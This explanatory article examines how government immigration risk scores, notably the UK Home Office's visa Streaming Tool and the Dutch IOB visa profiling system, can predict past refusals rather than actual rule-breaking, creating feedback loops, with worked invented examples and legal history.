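# Objective Misspecification in Government Immigration Risk Scoring

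## What immigration risk scores are meant to predict, and how the target can be wrong

An immigration risk score is a number, grade or category that a government assigns to someone who wants to enter or stay in a country. Officials use it to decide how closely to examine a case and, in some systems, whether to detain someone. Visa departments score applicants, border agencies score travellers, and enforcement agencies score couples who plan to marry, people they might deport and people they have already arrested. The number of uses is growing. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a survey for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, describes AI tools that the UK now uses or is testing to estimate the age of asylum seekers, summarise their interviews and rank immigration cases by priority.

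Objective misspecification occurs when a risk score predicts or optimises something other than what the agency needs to find out. A visa department wants to know whether a visitor will leave on time, but its files mostly show whether officers refused similar people in the past. A model can predict those refusals very well and still be poor at predicting who will leave.

### One visa application, from form to decision

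The Dutch foreign ministry (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken) describes its system for short-stay visas, which admit visitors to the Schengen area of European countries, step by step in *Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen* ("information-supported decision-making", 2023). A person applies at a Dutch consulate or through an outside company that collects the forms. Staff enter the form in the ministry's visa case system, which then queries a separate analysis environment.

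Two checks run there. The first searches the files of the ministry and other Dutch agencies for records on the applicant, the sponsor or the employer, such as an earlier overstay, an asylum claim or forged papers. The second compares the application with profiles, which are combinations of characteristics that the ministry has drawn from past applications. A profile can draw on seven characteristics: main purpose of the trip, nationality, age group, sex, place of application, marital status and occupation. It must include at least three of them and mix personal details with details of the application. A profile can therefore combine nationality, sex and purpose of travel, but it cannot consist of nationality, age and sex alone.

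The software weighs the matches and produces a score, always giving more weight to information about the applicant, sponsor or employer than to a profile. It then uses the score to assign the application to one of three tracks: fast, regular or intensive. Most applications go on the fast track and a small share go on the intensive one. The regular track is for people who have no history in the system and fit no profile. This is triage, meaning that cases get different amounts of scrutiny before anyone decides them.

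An officer sees the track and a short description of any match, but not the underlying records, and decides how closely to examine the application and whether to grant the visa. The officer can refuse only on a ground in the EU's Visa Code, and the track is not one. The ministry adds, reasonably, that intensive treatment can help an applicant, because the officer may hold an extra interview where a hurried colleague would have refused over a missing document. But an officer who opens a file marked "intensive" also already knows that something counted against the applicant.

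### Points, profiles and learned models

Some scores come from a hand-written points system, in which officials list the factors that matter and assign each a value. The US Risk Classification Assessment works this way. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and detains migrants inside the country, has used it since 2012 to recommend whom to detain and whom to release. Evans and Koulish (2020) published the assessment's scoring rules in *Manipulating Risk* after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

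Analysts build a statistical profile from counts of past cases. They group the cases by shared characteristics and flag a group when its record meets some criterion. The Dutch system works this way. The ministry stresses that civil servants wrote its if-then rules and that the algorithm does not teach itself. That is true of the rules, but past applications determine which groups the rules turn into a profile.

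To build a machine-learned model, software searches old cases for patterns associated with a given outcome and derives rules from them. Canada's visitor visa triage is built around one such model, a decision tree, which is a branching series of simple questions. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Is This Not Enough?* that when outside reviewers suggested trying more complex models, the immigration department kept the tree because staff could explain it. Tools that combine learned rules with rules written by officers are also common, and the department runs some of these too.

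Being explainable or not self-learning has no bearing on whether a system predicts the right thing. Agencies often cite these properties in a system's defense, and both are worth having.

### Why agencies score people

Agencies have serious reasons to use these tools. They have large caseloads and few officers, and time spent on simple files leaves less for difficult ones. By Evans and Koulish's count, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) arrests as many as 500,000 migrants a year. In *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) presents its tools as a way to shorten queues and free officers for complex work. Some of the tools approve eligibility in routine cases. None refuses anyone or recommends refusal, and officers still approve most of the files that the visitor-record tool passes to them. The DHS catalogue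 entry *DID(IT)* gives a similar purpose for IMPACT, an engine that flags risk factors in applications for immigration benefits so that the agency can plan interviews and reviews.

Unaided human judgment is not a neutral baseline either. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) cites research that found emotions, stereotypes and cultural values influenced immigration officers, leading them to treat people differently by nationality, race and religion. It also cites backlogs at the UK Home Office and burnout among US immigration judges. An agency that stops using its model will still have to prioritise some cases over others. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without the model, which is usually to apply manual priority categories. Some advocates for immigrants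 welcomed the US detention tool, hoping that a uniform measure of risk would reduce detention.

All of this supports sorting cases, but whether it supports a given score depends on what the score tracks. A score with the wrong target has a wider effect than a prejudiced officer because it skews every case in the same direction, not only the cases one officer handles.

### Objective, target, label and proxy

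The objective of a risk score is what the agency must establish, such as whether a visitor will leave on time or whether a migrant will abscond. The target is the measurable thing the system predicts or scores. Objective misspecification is a gap between the objective and the target. A label is the recorded outcome of a past case, such as "refused". Analysts use labels to build a model or rule. A proxy is a measurable stand-in, either for the objective or for a personal characteristic such as ethnicity.

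Let X be what the agency knows about a person, Y* the outcome it cares about, and Y the label in its files. The agency needs the probability of Y* given X, but a model trained on the files estimates the probability of Y given X. The usual accuracy test compares the model's predictions with labels held back from training, so it checks only the estimate of Y and cannot show that Y was the wrong thing to predict.

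The best-known example is a widely used American healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' medical costs as a proxy for their medical needs. It seemed about equally accurate at predicting costs for Black and White patients. But Zhang and Coston (2026) recount in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, because spending did not reflect need equally across the two groups. More data would not have helped, because it only makes a model better at capturing a flawed target, as Hardt and Recht (2021) observe in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*.

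Choosing a target also requires deciding which outcomes should count as bad. In an answer printed by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government gave illegal stay and asylum claims made after the ministry granted a visa as two examples of the information from other agencies that enters its visa system. Only illegal stay breaks the rules, because claiming asylum is a legal right.

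### Four forms of the fault

**The label records an official decision.** Canada's immigration department says its software can scan old files to estimate how likely an officer would be to approve a similar one. The target is therefore officers' behaviour, which is a good proxy for eligibility if officers judged well. If they were too harsh on some kind of applicant, the model learns to be too harsh as well. The department checks that its tools give results consistent with full human review, but a model that had learned to be too harsh from officers would pass that test.

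Hand-written rules can contain the same fault. The UK Government's *Equality (Transit Visa, Entry Clearance ...) Authorisation 2011*, a ministerial order that has since been archived, let officials examine visa applications more rigorously if the applicant's nationality was on an approved list. One way for a nationality to qualify was for its visa refusals, "adverse decisions" and breaches of immigration law to exceed both 150 in total and 50 for every 1,000 people admitted in at least one of the previous three months. A nationality would therefore qualify if, in one of those months, the UK admitted 1,000 of its nationals and refused visas to 160, even if nobody broke any rule. For border checks, the order used a separate count that excluded visa refusals but not other adverse decisions, so its drafters could distinguish visa refusals from the rest of the count. If extra scrutiny produces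 more refusals and those refusals justify the next list, the result is a feedback loop.

**Outcomes are missing for people whom officials refused or detained.** Nobody learns whether a refused visitor would have overstayed. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. Banks likewise never learn whether a rejected borrower would have repaid.

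Take 100 invented visa applicants, half from group A and half from group B. Officers refuse 40 and admit 60, of whom 6 overstay.

| | Applied | Refused | Admitted | Overstayed | Overstay rate among the admitted | Possible rate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 5 | 45 | 4 | 9% | 8% to 18% |
| Group B | 50 | 35 | 15 | 2 | 13% | 4% to 74% |
| All | 100 | 40 | 60 | 6 | 10% | 6% to 46% |

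The last column gives the range of overstay rates consistent with the records. The low end assumes that none of the refused applicants would have overstayed, and the high end assumes that all of them would have. A model trained to predict refusals would rate group B seven times as risky as group A, because officers refused 70% of group B and 10% of group A. A model trained on overstays among admitted applicants would rate group B about 1.5 times as risky. The records are also consistent with group B being the less risky group. Counting every refusal as a bad outcome means assuming that officers never refused anyone who would have left on time, which corresponds to the top of each range.

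Statisticians can sometimes estimate how refused visa applicants would have behaved, under two conditions that Zhang and Coston set out for a closely related problem. The first is that, among people with the same recorded details, those refused would have behaved like those admitted. The second is that officers admitted at least some people with each set of details. If both hold, the overstay rate among admitted people with a given set of details equals the rate that would result if everyone with those details were admitted. The first condition is doubtful because officers who interview applicants notice things that are never recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this harder case, where the decision-maker saw more than the data show, and finds that the data narrow the range of possible answers but do not identify a single one.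 In detention, the second condition can fail too, because a person in custody cannot miss a hearing, and a rule that detains everyone with certain details therefore leaves no outcomes for that group.

Analysts who use an AI system to build a risk model can't rely on it to account for earlier decisions that altered the recorded outcomes. Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for data with this problem. Without a hint, the six older models never accounted for it in the child-welfare and healthcare tasks, while the five newer ones did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the method, the rate rose to at least 99%.

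**A group characteristic stands in for individual conduct.** A past overstay found by the Dutch system is something the applicant did, whereas a profile reflects what happened with other people's applications. All statistical prediction generalises from other people, so this is not a fault in itself. It becomes one when the characteristic is tied more closely to the label than to the conduct it is meant to record. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, 2024) disputes the common view that extra data can only improve a risk score. Arrests depend on where people live as well as what they do, because police watch some neighbourhoods more than others. Adding neighbourhood to a model can therefore improve its predictions of arrests but worsen its predictions of crime. Nationality can have the same effect in a visa model if officers have long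 been stricter with holders of some passports.

**The agency changes the scoring to fit a policy.** Here the data may be sound and the original target reasonable. Evans and Koulish found that ICE changed the points for certain offences and the thresholds between risk levels, so that characteristics once rated as a low risk of danger were now rated as moderate. One aim was to reduce how often supervisors overrode the tool's recommendation. The output was still called risk, but it had moved closer to what the agency already wanted to do.

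### Why nationality is a special case

Immigration law distinguishes between people by nationality from the start, although a rule that treated people worse because of their passport would be hard to defend in most public services. The European Union, for example, lists the countries whose citizens need a visa for a short visit and those whose citizens do not. An objection that a visa score "uses nationality" therefore needs more detail to show that the score is flawed.

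Britain's *Equality Act 2010* bans race discrimination in public functions, with an explicit exception for immigration work. The exception covers distinctions by nationality and ethnic or national origins when a minister makes them personally, or when a minister or immigration legislation authorises them. It does not cover colour, which the Act also counts as part of race. The Dutch ministry, by contrast, allows nationality in a profile, but not race or ethnicity. In a reply to the Tweede Kamer, the government relied on a ruling of 14 February 2023 by the Court of Appeal in The Hague. The court held that distinguishing by nationality in a risk assessment is not in itself discrimination if it is relevant to reaching the right decision on a visa.

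That test depends on what counts as evidence of relevance. An agency can use records of overstaying or forged documents to argue for relevance, though refusals leave gaps in those records. A record of refusals shows only that officers have treated a nationality strictly in the past.

Leaving ethnicity out of the data does not rule out ethnic discrimination, because nationality and ethnicity overlap. A rule that names no protected group is indirectly discriminatory if it puts one at a disadvantage without adequate justification, and a nationality rule can have that effect. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) separates permissible proxies, which are reasonable substitutes for the intended outcome, from impermissible ones such as race, and warns that a model can pass a test on permissible proxies while strongly predicting impermissible ones. An agency could check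 whether a visa score predicts applicants' ethnic origin better than it predicts overstaying, but only if it has data on both.

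## The UK visa streaming tool: nationality lists and a feedback loop, 2015 to 2020

From 2015 until August 2020, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, sorted visa applications with software called the Streaming Tool. The tool rated each application red, amber or green for risk, and an officer then decided the application. By the end, the Home Office had largely confined the tool to visit visas, the biggest visa category, and a few smaller categories.

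UK rules require visitors to leave at the end of their trip, do only permitted activities and have enough money. The Streaming Tool used some evidence of whether people met these requirements. It also used a confidential list of nationalities, and a nationality could get onto that list because officers had refused visas to its citizens.

### How an application got its colour

A clerk entered the application and the tool classified it. David Bolt, then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, described the tool as a decision tree of yes/no questions in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017). By the time of his report *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (2020), it was a database that gave points for several factors, including nationality, age, travel history, reason for travel, and local risk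 profiles based on details such as occupation. It also scored 12 months of "immigration harm" data on groups of similar applicants. Small changes could alter the result. Staff in Croydon, south London, recalled that temporarily removing a single question had turned some green cases amber.

Managers told Bolt's inspectors that they gave the tool data on known abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions after arrival. But the Home Office defined its higher ratings by the likelihood of refusal: amber applications had "potential for refusal" and red ones appeared more likely to be refused. The target had shifted from whether a visitor would break the rules towards whether an officer would refuse the application.

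According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020), applicants whose nationality was on the nationality list automatically received a red rating, even if they had a steady job or a clean travel record. Nationalities not on the list could still add to an applicant's risk score. The Home Office confirmed to the campaigners who later sued it that nationality was a relevant factor, but it did not reveal the weight of each factor.

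### What the colour changed

Officers had daily targets that depended on the rating. Bolt obtained the targets for visit visas at the Croydon office and its decisions for January and February 2017:

| Rating | Expected decisions per officer per day | Applications | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 13,560 | 3.64% |
| Amber | 35 | 3,662 | 18.92% |
| Red | 25 | 6,421 | 51.41% |

In a seven-hour shift, those targets leave less than six minutes for a green application and about 17 for a red one. Officers used some of the extra time for what the Home Office calls enrichment, such as verifying documents, phoning an employer or interviewing a sponsor. Red applications made up 27% of the total and about 74% of the refusals.

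Later figures show the same pattern. When Bolt visited Croydon in August 2019, staff told him they were refusing 0.5% of green applications and 45% of red ones from African visitors. (UK Human Rights Blog compares a 99.5% success rate for green with 48.59% for red, but the first figure dates from 2019 and the second from 2017.) The pattern did not hold for people applying to settle in the UK. In early 2017 Croydon refused 37.5% of their amber applications and 27.8% of their red ones, so the colours did not rank their chance of refusal correctly.

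Officers needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one without extra checks or adverse information. Managers had to review decisions that matched the colour only as part of general quality checks. An eligible applicant with a red rating was therefore easier to refuse than to admit, and a manager was unlikely to notice a mistaken refusal. Overrides were still common. Croydon made more than 3,600 in those two months, with five managers in post.

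The Home Office also seems to have judged the tool by how often officers agreed with it. According to its guidance, staff who refined and used the tool properly would refuse very few green cases. In 2018, internal reviewers found that officers had granted 65% of red and 88% of amber applications from India, and concluded that the criteria "could be tighter". But officers could see the colour before they decided, so their agreement was weak evidence that the colour was right.

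In 2017 Bolt warned that the colour rating could sway officers through confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and that the tool risked becoming "a de facto decision-making tool". When his inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to defend them by citing the rating. The Home Office strongly rejected the concern. Two years later Bolt watched an officer grant two linked red applications after examining the evidence, and his team was confident that officers did not refuse red cases automatically. The inspectors were less sure that every green application got an individual assessment. A manager later told inspectors working under Bolt's successor, "Under the old system, red was refuse and green was issue" (Neal, 2023, *An inspection of visit visa operations*). That is an exaggeration for red, since about half of those applicants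 got their visas, but it is close to the figures for green.

Individual applicants could rarely tell why their applications were handled as they were. Tomlinson (2022), in *Category Errors*, describes the case of Robtel Neajai Pailey, a Liberian academic whose UK visa applications from the United States had gone fairly smoothly. When she applied from Ghana in 2018, nobody seemed to know where her passport was, and the delay forced her to cancel another trip. The tool is one possible explanation, but the reason remains unknown.

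### The arithmetic of the loop

The campaigners' central allegation was that the tool created a feedback loop. Once a nationality had enough "adverse events" to go on the list, the tool rated its citizens red. Officers examined those applications more closely and refused more of them. Each refusal counted as a new adverse event, which helped to keep the nationality on the list.

A simple formula shows why this could happen even if the listed nationality was no riskier than any other. The refusal rate is

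r = pd + (1 − p)f

where p is the share of applicants who are truly ineligible, d is the share of those whom officers catch, and f is the share of eligible applicants whom officers wrongly refuse. Take two nationalities, each with 1,000 applicants, of whom 10% are ineligible. All the numbers here are invented. Officers examine the red nationality closely and with suspicion, so d is 90% and f is 8%. They examine the green one briefly and with trust, so d is 40% and f is 1%.

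| | Ineligible, refused | Eligible, refused | Refusal rate | Ineligible, admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red nationality | 90 | 72 | 16.2% | 10 |
| Green nationality | 40 | 9 | 4.9% | 60 |

Suppose that next year's list includes every nationality with a refusal rate above 10%. The red nationality stays on the list and the green one stays off, although their applicants are equally likely to be ineligible. The list would look right to an official who checked it against the refusal rates.

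Getting off the list is also much harder than staying off it. With these values of d and f, the red nationality would drop below the 10% line only if its ineligible share fell to about 2.4%, while the green nationality would stay below the line until its ineligible share reached 23%.

This can happen even if officers are not prejudiced. If they wrongly refused only 1% of eligible applicants in each group, the red nationality's refusal rate would still be 9.9%, twice the green rate, because closer checks catch more ineligible applicants. Prejudice or confirmation bias raises f and widens the gap.

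Suppose instead that the list counted only rule-breaking after arrival, and that every ineligible person who got in went on to break the rules. The red nationality would then have 10 offenders among 838 people admitted, or 1.2%, and the green one 60 among 951, or 6.3%. The ranking would reverse, and the next list would move scrutiny towards the group officers had been neglecting. This measure is also flawed, because nobody observes what refused applicants would have done, but it would not count the list's own effects as evidence of risk.

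UK Human Rights Blog reports that the ministerial order behind the tool counted overstaying and unauthorised work as adverse events, as well as visa refusals. The 2011 order had similarly combined refusals with breaches. The feedback loop was built into the rules, but the Home Office kept the list secret, so outsiders cannot work out how many nationalities stayed on it because of refusals alone.

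Croydon's refusal rates do not show whether the tool sorted applicants well either. If officers refused 90% of ineligible applicants, a 51% refusal rate for red-rated applicants could mean that 55% of them were ineligible and officers wrongly refused 4% of the rest. It could equally mean that 20% were ineligible and officers wrongly refused 42% of the rest. The tool would be sorting applicants well in the first case, but would be a serious injustice in the second.

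### The legal challenge

The Financial Times reported on the tool in June 2019, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *The use of Artificial Intelligence by the Home Office* (2019). The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a legal charity, and Foxglove, a non-profit that challenges harmful uses of technology, took up the case. The Digital Freedom Fund, which helped pay for the litigation, describes a lengthy effort just to find out how the algorithm worked. *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Trendall, 2020) reports that the groups asked the High Court in June 2020 to declare the algorithm unlawful and stop its use.

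Their first ground was that the tool directly discriminated by race, because its list named nationalities. An agency generally cannot defend direct discrimination as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, as it can with indirect discrimination. The Home Office therefore relied on the Equality Act's immigration exception, for which it needed a minister's authorisation.

The minister had given such an authorisation, but only for a "more rigorous examination" of applications from listed nationalities. The campaigners argued that the ratings also affected the decisions themselves. In terms of the formula, the authorisation allowed officers to raise d by looking harder for ineligible applicants, but not to raise f. A more careful examination ought to clear more eligible people, so if red ratings made officers quicker to refuse eligible people, the tool's effect went beyond what the minister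 had authorised.

The groups pointed to the gap between red and green refusal rates as evidence of confirmation bias. The gap is consistent with bias but does not prove it, because the Croydon figures can be read in two ways. The groups also cited Bolt's phrase about a de facto decision-making tool as a finding, when he had warned only of the risk that the streaming tool would become one. The approval rules and the managers' use of ratings to defend disputed decisions were better evidence for the groups' case.

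The second ground was irrationality, which allows a court to strike down an official decision that makes no sense. The campaigners said that applicants from some countries were rated high risk partly because the tool had rated people like them high risk before. This argument did not depend on proving that any officer was biased. The campaigners also argued that the Home Office had never carried out the legally required data protection assessment.

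The Home Office disputed this account. It had told inspectors that a rating was only indicative and that officers assessed the credibility and evidence of each application. It also resisted explaining the tool in more detail because it said "unscrupulous parties" could exploit the information. Bolt accepted that risk in a statement published by his office, ICIBI, though he still wanted more openness. The objection has some force for individual risk profiles, since a forger who knows which documents trigger a check can avoid them, but it is weaker for a nationality list because few people can change nationality to get a better score.

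### Withdrawal without a judgment

On 3 August 2020 government lawyers wrote that the Home Secretary, Priti Patel, would suspend the tool from 7 August "pending a redesign". The redesign would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality, and the department aimed to finish it by 30 October. Until then staff would sort applications by "person-centric attributes", such as previous travel, and ignore nationality. *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), published by Monckton Chambers, where two of the charity's barristers practise, reports that the department also promised to carry out equality and data protection assessments for any new system and disclose them.

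JCWI's legal policy director, Chai Patel, said that the decision to suspend the tool "effectively concedes the claim", as quoted in EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications*. The government's lawyers wrote that the redesign did not mean the Home Secretary accepted the allegations and that low visa numbers during the pandemic made it a convenient time for the work, and they invited the claimants to withdraw. Senior managers later acknowledged to Neal's inspectors that the legal challenge had made them reconsider their approach, so convenience was at most part of the reason.

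No court ruled on the tool, so the legal challenge set no precedent on whether a self-reinforcing list is irrational, or on how far a rating can influence an officer before it goes beyond what an authorisation for closer examination allows. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* calls the case the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm, which is a fair description of the result.

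### The replacement

The interim system sorted applications by four criteria: whether the applicant had recently travelled to the UK or Ireland, or lived in certain European countries; whether the trip would cost no more than a tenth of their annual income; whether they or their sponsor had been in work for two years; and whether they would stay for less than a month. Applications that met three of these criteria were classed as "non-complex" and went to a junior officer for a decision. The rest went to a more senior grade.

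The Home Office resumed using nationality on 30 October 2021, a year after the target date for the redesign. The following month it partly automated the process and named it the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS). Under a new ministerial authorisation, a nationality now goes on the list because of asylum claims by its citizens or visa refusals for deception, such as the use of false documents. Ordinary refusals, such as those where an officer doubted the applicant would go home, no longer count.

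This makes the loop narrower, because a forged bank statement is evidence of conduct. But officers scrutinise listed nationalities more closely, so they are more likely to find forgeries among them. During one week in Croydon, staff found 80 to 100 forgeries through checks triggered by CARS, markedly more than they had found before. The checks catch real fraud, but they also produce the statistics that justify more checks on the same groups.

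Asylum claims raise a different problem, because claiming asylum is lawful. Neal describes a profile that sent every applicant of one nationality seeking a six-month visa at a particular centre to the complex track. The Home Office justified it on the grounds that around 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after receiving a visa. The other 94% also faced a longer wait. Of the visit applications received on 1 November 2022, officers resolved 92% of non-complex ones within 15 working days but only 50% of complex ones. The department's equality assessments nevertheless predicted "minimal" effects on service.

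Neal concluded that the Home Office was, on balance, meeting its equality duties. In 81 of 100 sampled cases, his inspectors saw no sign that the routing had influenced the decision. In the other 19, officers had noted that they took the routing into account, but said this was standard wording. However, one office was sending all first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, and the inspectors could not establish a legal basis for this practice.

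Outsiders still have only partial information about CARS. For the doctoral thesis *The Digital Hostile Environment*, Narita (2024) requested the tool's equality and data protection assessments under freedom-of-information law. In April 2024 the Home Office released part of the equality assessment but did not provide the data protection assessment, despite the promise its lawyers had made in 2020.

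ICIBI's *An inspection of overstayers*, based on visits in 2025, counts more than 200 risk profiles for visit visas, compared with the 41 that routed applications as complex at the end of 2022. CARS sent 21% of the 4.23 million visit applications received between January 2024 and June 2025 to the complex track. CARS checks whether an applicant has overstayed before, but the Home Office leaves overstaying out of the data behind the risk profiles because it considers the records too unreliable. A senior manager said asylum claims were a key focus because they were measurable and expensive. Some officers told the inspectors that they did not routinely consider whether a visitor might overstay.

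## The Dutch visa profiling system: what a gap in refusal rates can show

The Dutch foreign ministry says it deliberately departed from the British method when it designed its visa triage. In the UK, a listed nationality was enough for a red rating. The Dutch system, Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen (IOB), assigns each application to a fast, regular or intensive track and uses nationality only in combination with other characteristics.

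IOB drew little public attention until April 2023, when the newspaper NRC and a group of investigative journalists published leaked documents about it. Lighthouse Reports' *Whistleblower reveals Netherlands' use of secret and potentially illegal algorithm* gives refusal rates, as of March 2023, of 33% on the intensive track and 3.5% on the "normal", low-risk track. The journalists presented the gap as a sign that a high score can have serious consequences, but the ministry maintains that the track has no bearing on the decision.

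### From past applications to a profile

Wopke Hoekstra, then foreign minister, explained the profiles in answers printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Podt (beiden D66)* (2023). Every month the software applies the officials' rules to current data and produces about 1,100 profiles. Most are favourable, and only a small number flag a risk. A profile lasts at most a month, but the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken keeps the underlying data for up to five years. Some of that data comes from the immigration service, the repatriation service, the border police and the labour inspectorate.

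The government has not published the criteria for turning a group into a risk profile. Its Algorithm Register entry for *Information Supported Decision* mentions "various conditions" without listing them and marks the code as not yet public.

The risk profiles in the leaked documents include one for Surinamese men aged 26 to 40 who applied in Paramaribo and one for unmarried Nepalese men of about 35 to 40 who wanted a tourist visa. The ministry's main safeguard is that a profile may not consist of nationality, age and sex alone, and the Surinamese profile shows how little this can achieve. The profile meets the rule by adding the place of application. But Paramaribo is the capital of Suriname, where Surinamese men living in the country would normally apply, so for most of the people it covers, the profile amounts to nationality, age and sex.

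When members of parliament asked about Paramaribo, Hoekstra correctly told them that IOB did not give everyone who applied there a high score, but many applicants did get one. According to Dutch News' *Privacy watchdog summons for foreign minister over visa profiling*, the ministry's data protection officer calculated that 17% of Surinamese men's applications went to the intensive track in 2022.

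### One gap, three explanations

IOB may be good at finding weak applications, in which case officers should refuse more applications on the intensive track. Or the track may cause refusals, either because officers check more thoroughly and find problems they would have missed elsewhere, or because the track makes them suspicious of people who qualify. The refusal-rate formula used for the British tool gives the same gap in all three cases. The figures below are invented and assume 1,000 applications on each track.

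| Explanation | Track | Ineligible | Ineligible, refused | Eligible, refused | Refusal rate | Ineligible, admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak applications | Intensive | 360 | 324 | 6 | 33% | 36 |
| | Normal | 28 | 25 | 10 | 3.5% | 3 |
| Closer checks | Intensive | 350 | 330 | 0 | 33% | 20 |
| | Normal | 350 | 35 | 0 | 3.5% | 315 |
| Suspicion | Intensive | 100 | 90 | 240 | 33% | 10 |
| | Normal | 100 | 30 | 5 | 3.5% | 70 |

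The truth is probably a mixture of these extremes. IOB almost certainly finds some weak applications, because a past overstay or a forged document weighs more in the score than any profile. But the 33% combines people who have such a record with people who only resemble past applicants, so it cannot show whether the profiles work. Records from other agencies can explain only a small part of the sorting. In a later study for the ministry, these records matched an average of 0.63% of applications from all nationalities except Yemeni. Unless Surinamese men were very unusual, profiles or the ministry's own visa files account for most of the 17%.

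The two published rates are also incomplete, because IOB has three tracks. Members of parliament cited an overall refusal rate of 13% from an earlier set of answers. If a small share of applications had a 33% refusal rate and all the others had 3.5%, the average would be well below 13%. The 3.5% rate therefore probably covers only the fast track, which contains people with favourable profiles, and officers probably refuse a considerably higher share of applicants on the regular track.

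Hoekstra told the Tweede Kamer that IOB had no influence on any nationality's refusal rate. This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's own point that an extra interview can lead to approval of an application that would otherwise be refused. If the extra work changes some decisions, it also raises or lowers the refusal rate.

### Data that could separate the explanations

One test is to compare how often people admitted from each track break the rules. The last column of the table gives the expected rates, assuming, as in the British example, that every ineligible person who gets in breaks the rules. If IOB finds weak applications, about 5% of the people admitted from the intensive track would break them, against 0.3% from the normal track. The intensive track would have the lower rate if the gap in refusal rates came from closer checks (3% against 33%) or from suspicion (1.5% against 7%).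 The ministry would need reliable records of what visitors from each track did after arrival.

Experienced officers could re-examine a sample of refused applications without knowing which track each had been assigned to. They would find few mistakes if the refusals came from thorough checking, and many if they came from suspicion.

The ministry could measure the effect of the track more directly by giving intensive treatment to a random sample of fast-track applications. If officers still refused about 3.5% of them, the extra scrutiny would not explain the gap, but if they refused 33%, it would explain nearly all of it. In the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2023), Hoekstra's successor, Hanke Bruins Slot, listed the drawbacks of switching IOB off, including longer waits, more illegal stay, a higher risk of human trafficking and the need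 for officers to examine a sample of applications more closely. Drawing that sample at random would be a good way to find out whether IOB prevents any of the other harms she listed.

The ministry could also use data it already has to test whether the track affects refusals. IOB converts a score into a track, so some applicants fall just above the cut-off for intensive treatment and others just below it. These two groups should be very similar, so a sudden jump in refusals at the cut-off would point to the track as the cause.

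### The advice to stop

EU privacy law requires public bodies to have a data protection officer, an independent adviser who monitors how they use personal data. An earlier officer at the ministry had endorsed IOB, but a successor, Niels Westerlaken, did not. The leaked documents contain warnings from at least 2021, and in 2022 Westerlaken advised the ministry to "immediately stop profiling visa applicants" partly by nationality and treating them unequally as a result. That year an outside report found structural racism within the ministry. Hoekstra promised reform but, according to Lighthouse Reports, put off a decision on IOB.

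The ministry sought other opinions, and officials told the journalists that three experts had found its use of nationality proportionate and not discriminatory. The three appear to be the state's own law firm, a consultancy called Privacy Management Partners, and a lawyer at the justice ministry. Only the consultancy was clearly an outsider, and the justice ministry gave its view through informal contact about the main points.

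The consultancy also considered the process proper only if the algorithm was not biased, which it could not determine without a statistical study. The member of parliament Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz asked about this condition in October 2023, after Hoekstra had already told parliament, without qualification, that the algorithm was not discriminatory. The lawyers may well have been right that the ministry can lawfully use nationality, but that does not show that a particular profile predicts anything other than past refusals.

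The Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had spoken to Westerlaken several times and knew that the ministry had not followed the advice. In May 2023 it summoned Hoekstra to explain IOB in person, and its spokesman said the minister could not refuse. It also sent the ministry further written questions. Hoekstra confirmed in June that the regulator had not examined the software. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023), the government promised to tell parliament the outcome of the regulator's inquiry. No public finding appears to have followed by late 2026.

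### The ministry's tests for bias

In April 2024, Bruins Slot answered Dekker-Abdulaziz's questions with several pieces of evidence that IOB is not biased (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2024).

The refusal rate on the intensive track fell from almost 56% in 2017 to about 33%, which the minister took as a sign that the profiles were not causing ever more refusals. This is decent evidence against a feedback loop that keeps pushing refusals up. But a feedback loop can also keep the same groups under scrutiny while refusals are stable or falling, as long as their refusal rate stays above the level that triggers a profile. The rate on the intensive track could also have fallen because IOB began sending it applications that were less doubtful.

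The ministry also ran an experiment on its officers twice, in 2019 and after the consultancy's report. The second time, 42 officers considered six fictional applications. Different groups saw the same application with different track labels, and each officer said how they would decide and how certain they were. The label had no statistically detectable effect on the decisions or the officers' certainty.

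The design was sensible because the applications stayed the same while the label changed. But even if every officer decided all six cases, there were only 252 decisions, or about 84 per label, and a study of that size would probably miss a difference of ten percentage points. The officers also knew that no real applicant was involved. More importantly, the experiment tested only the suspicion that a label creates. On the real intensive track, officers may also interview the applicant and ask for more documents, and the experiment could not measure how many refusals this extra work produces.

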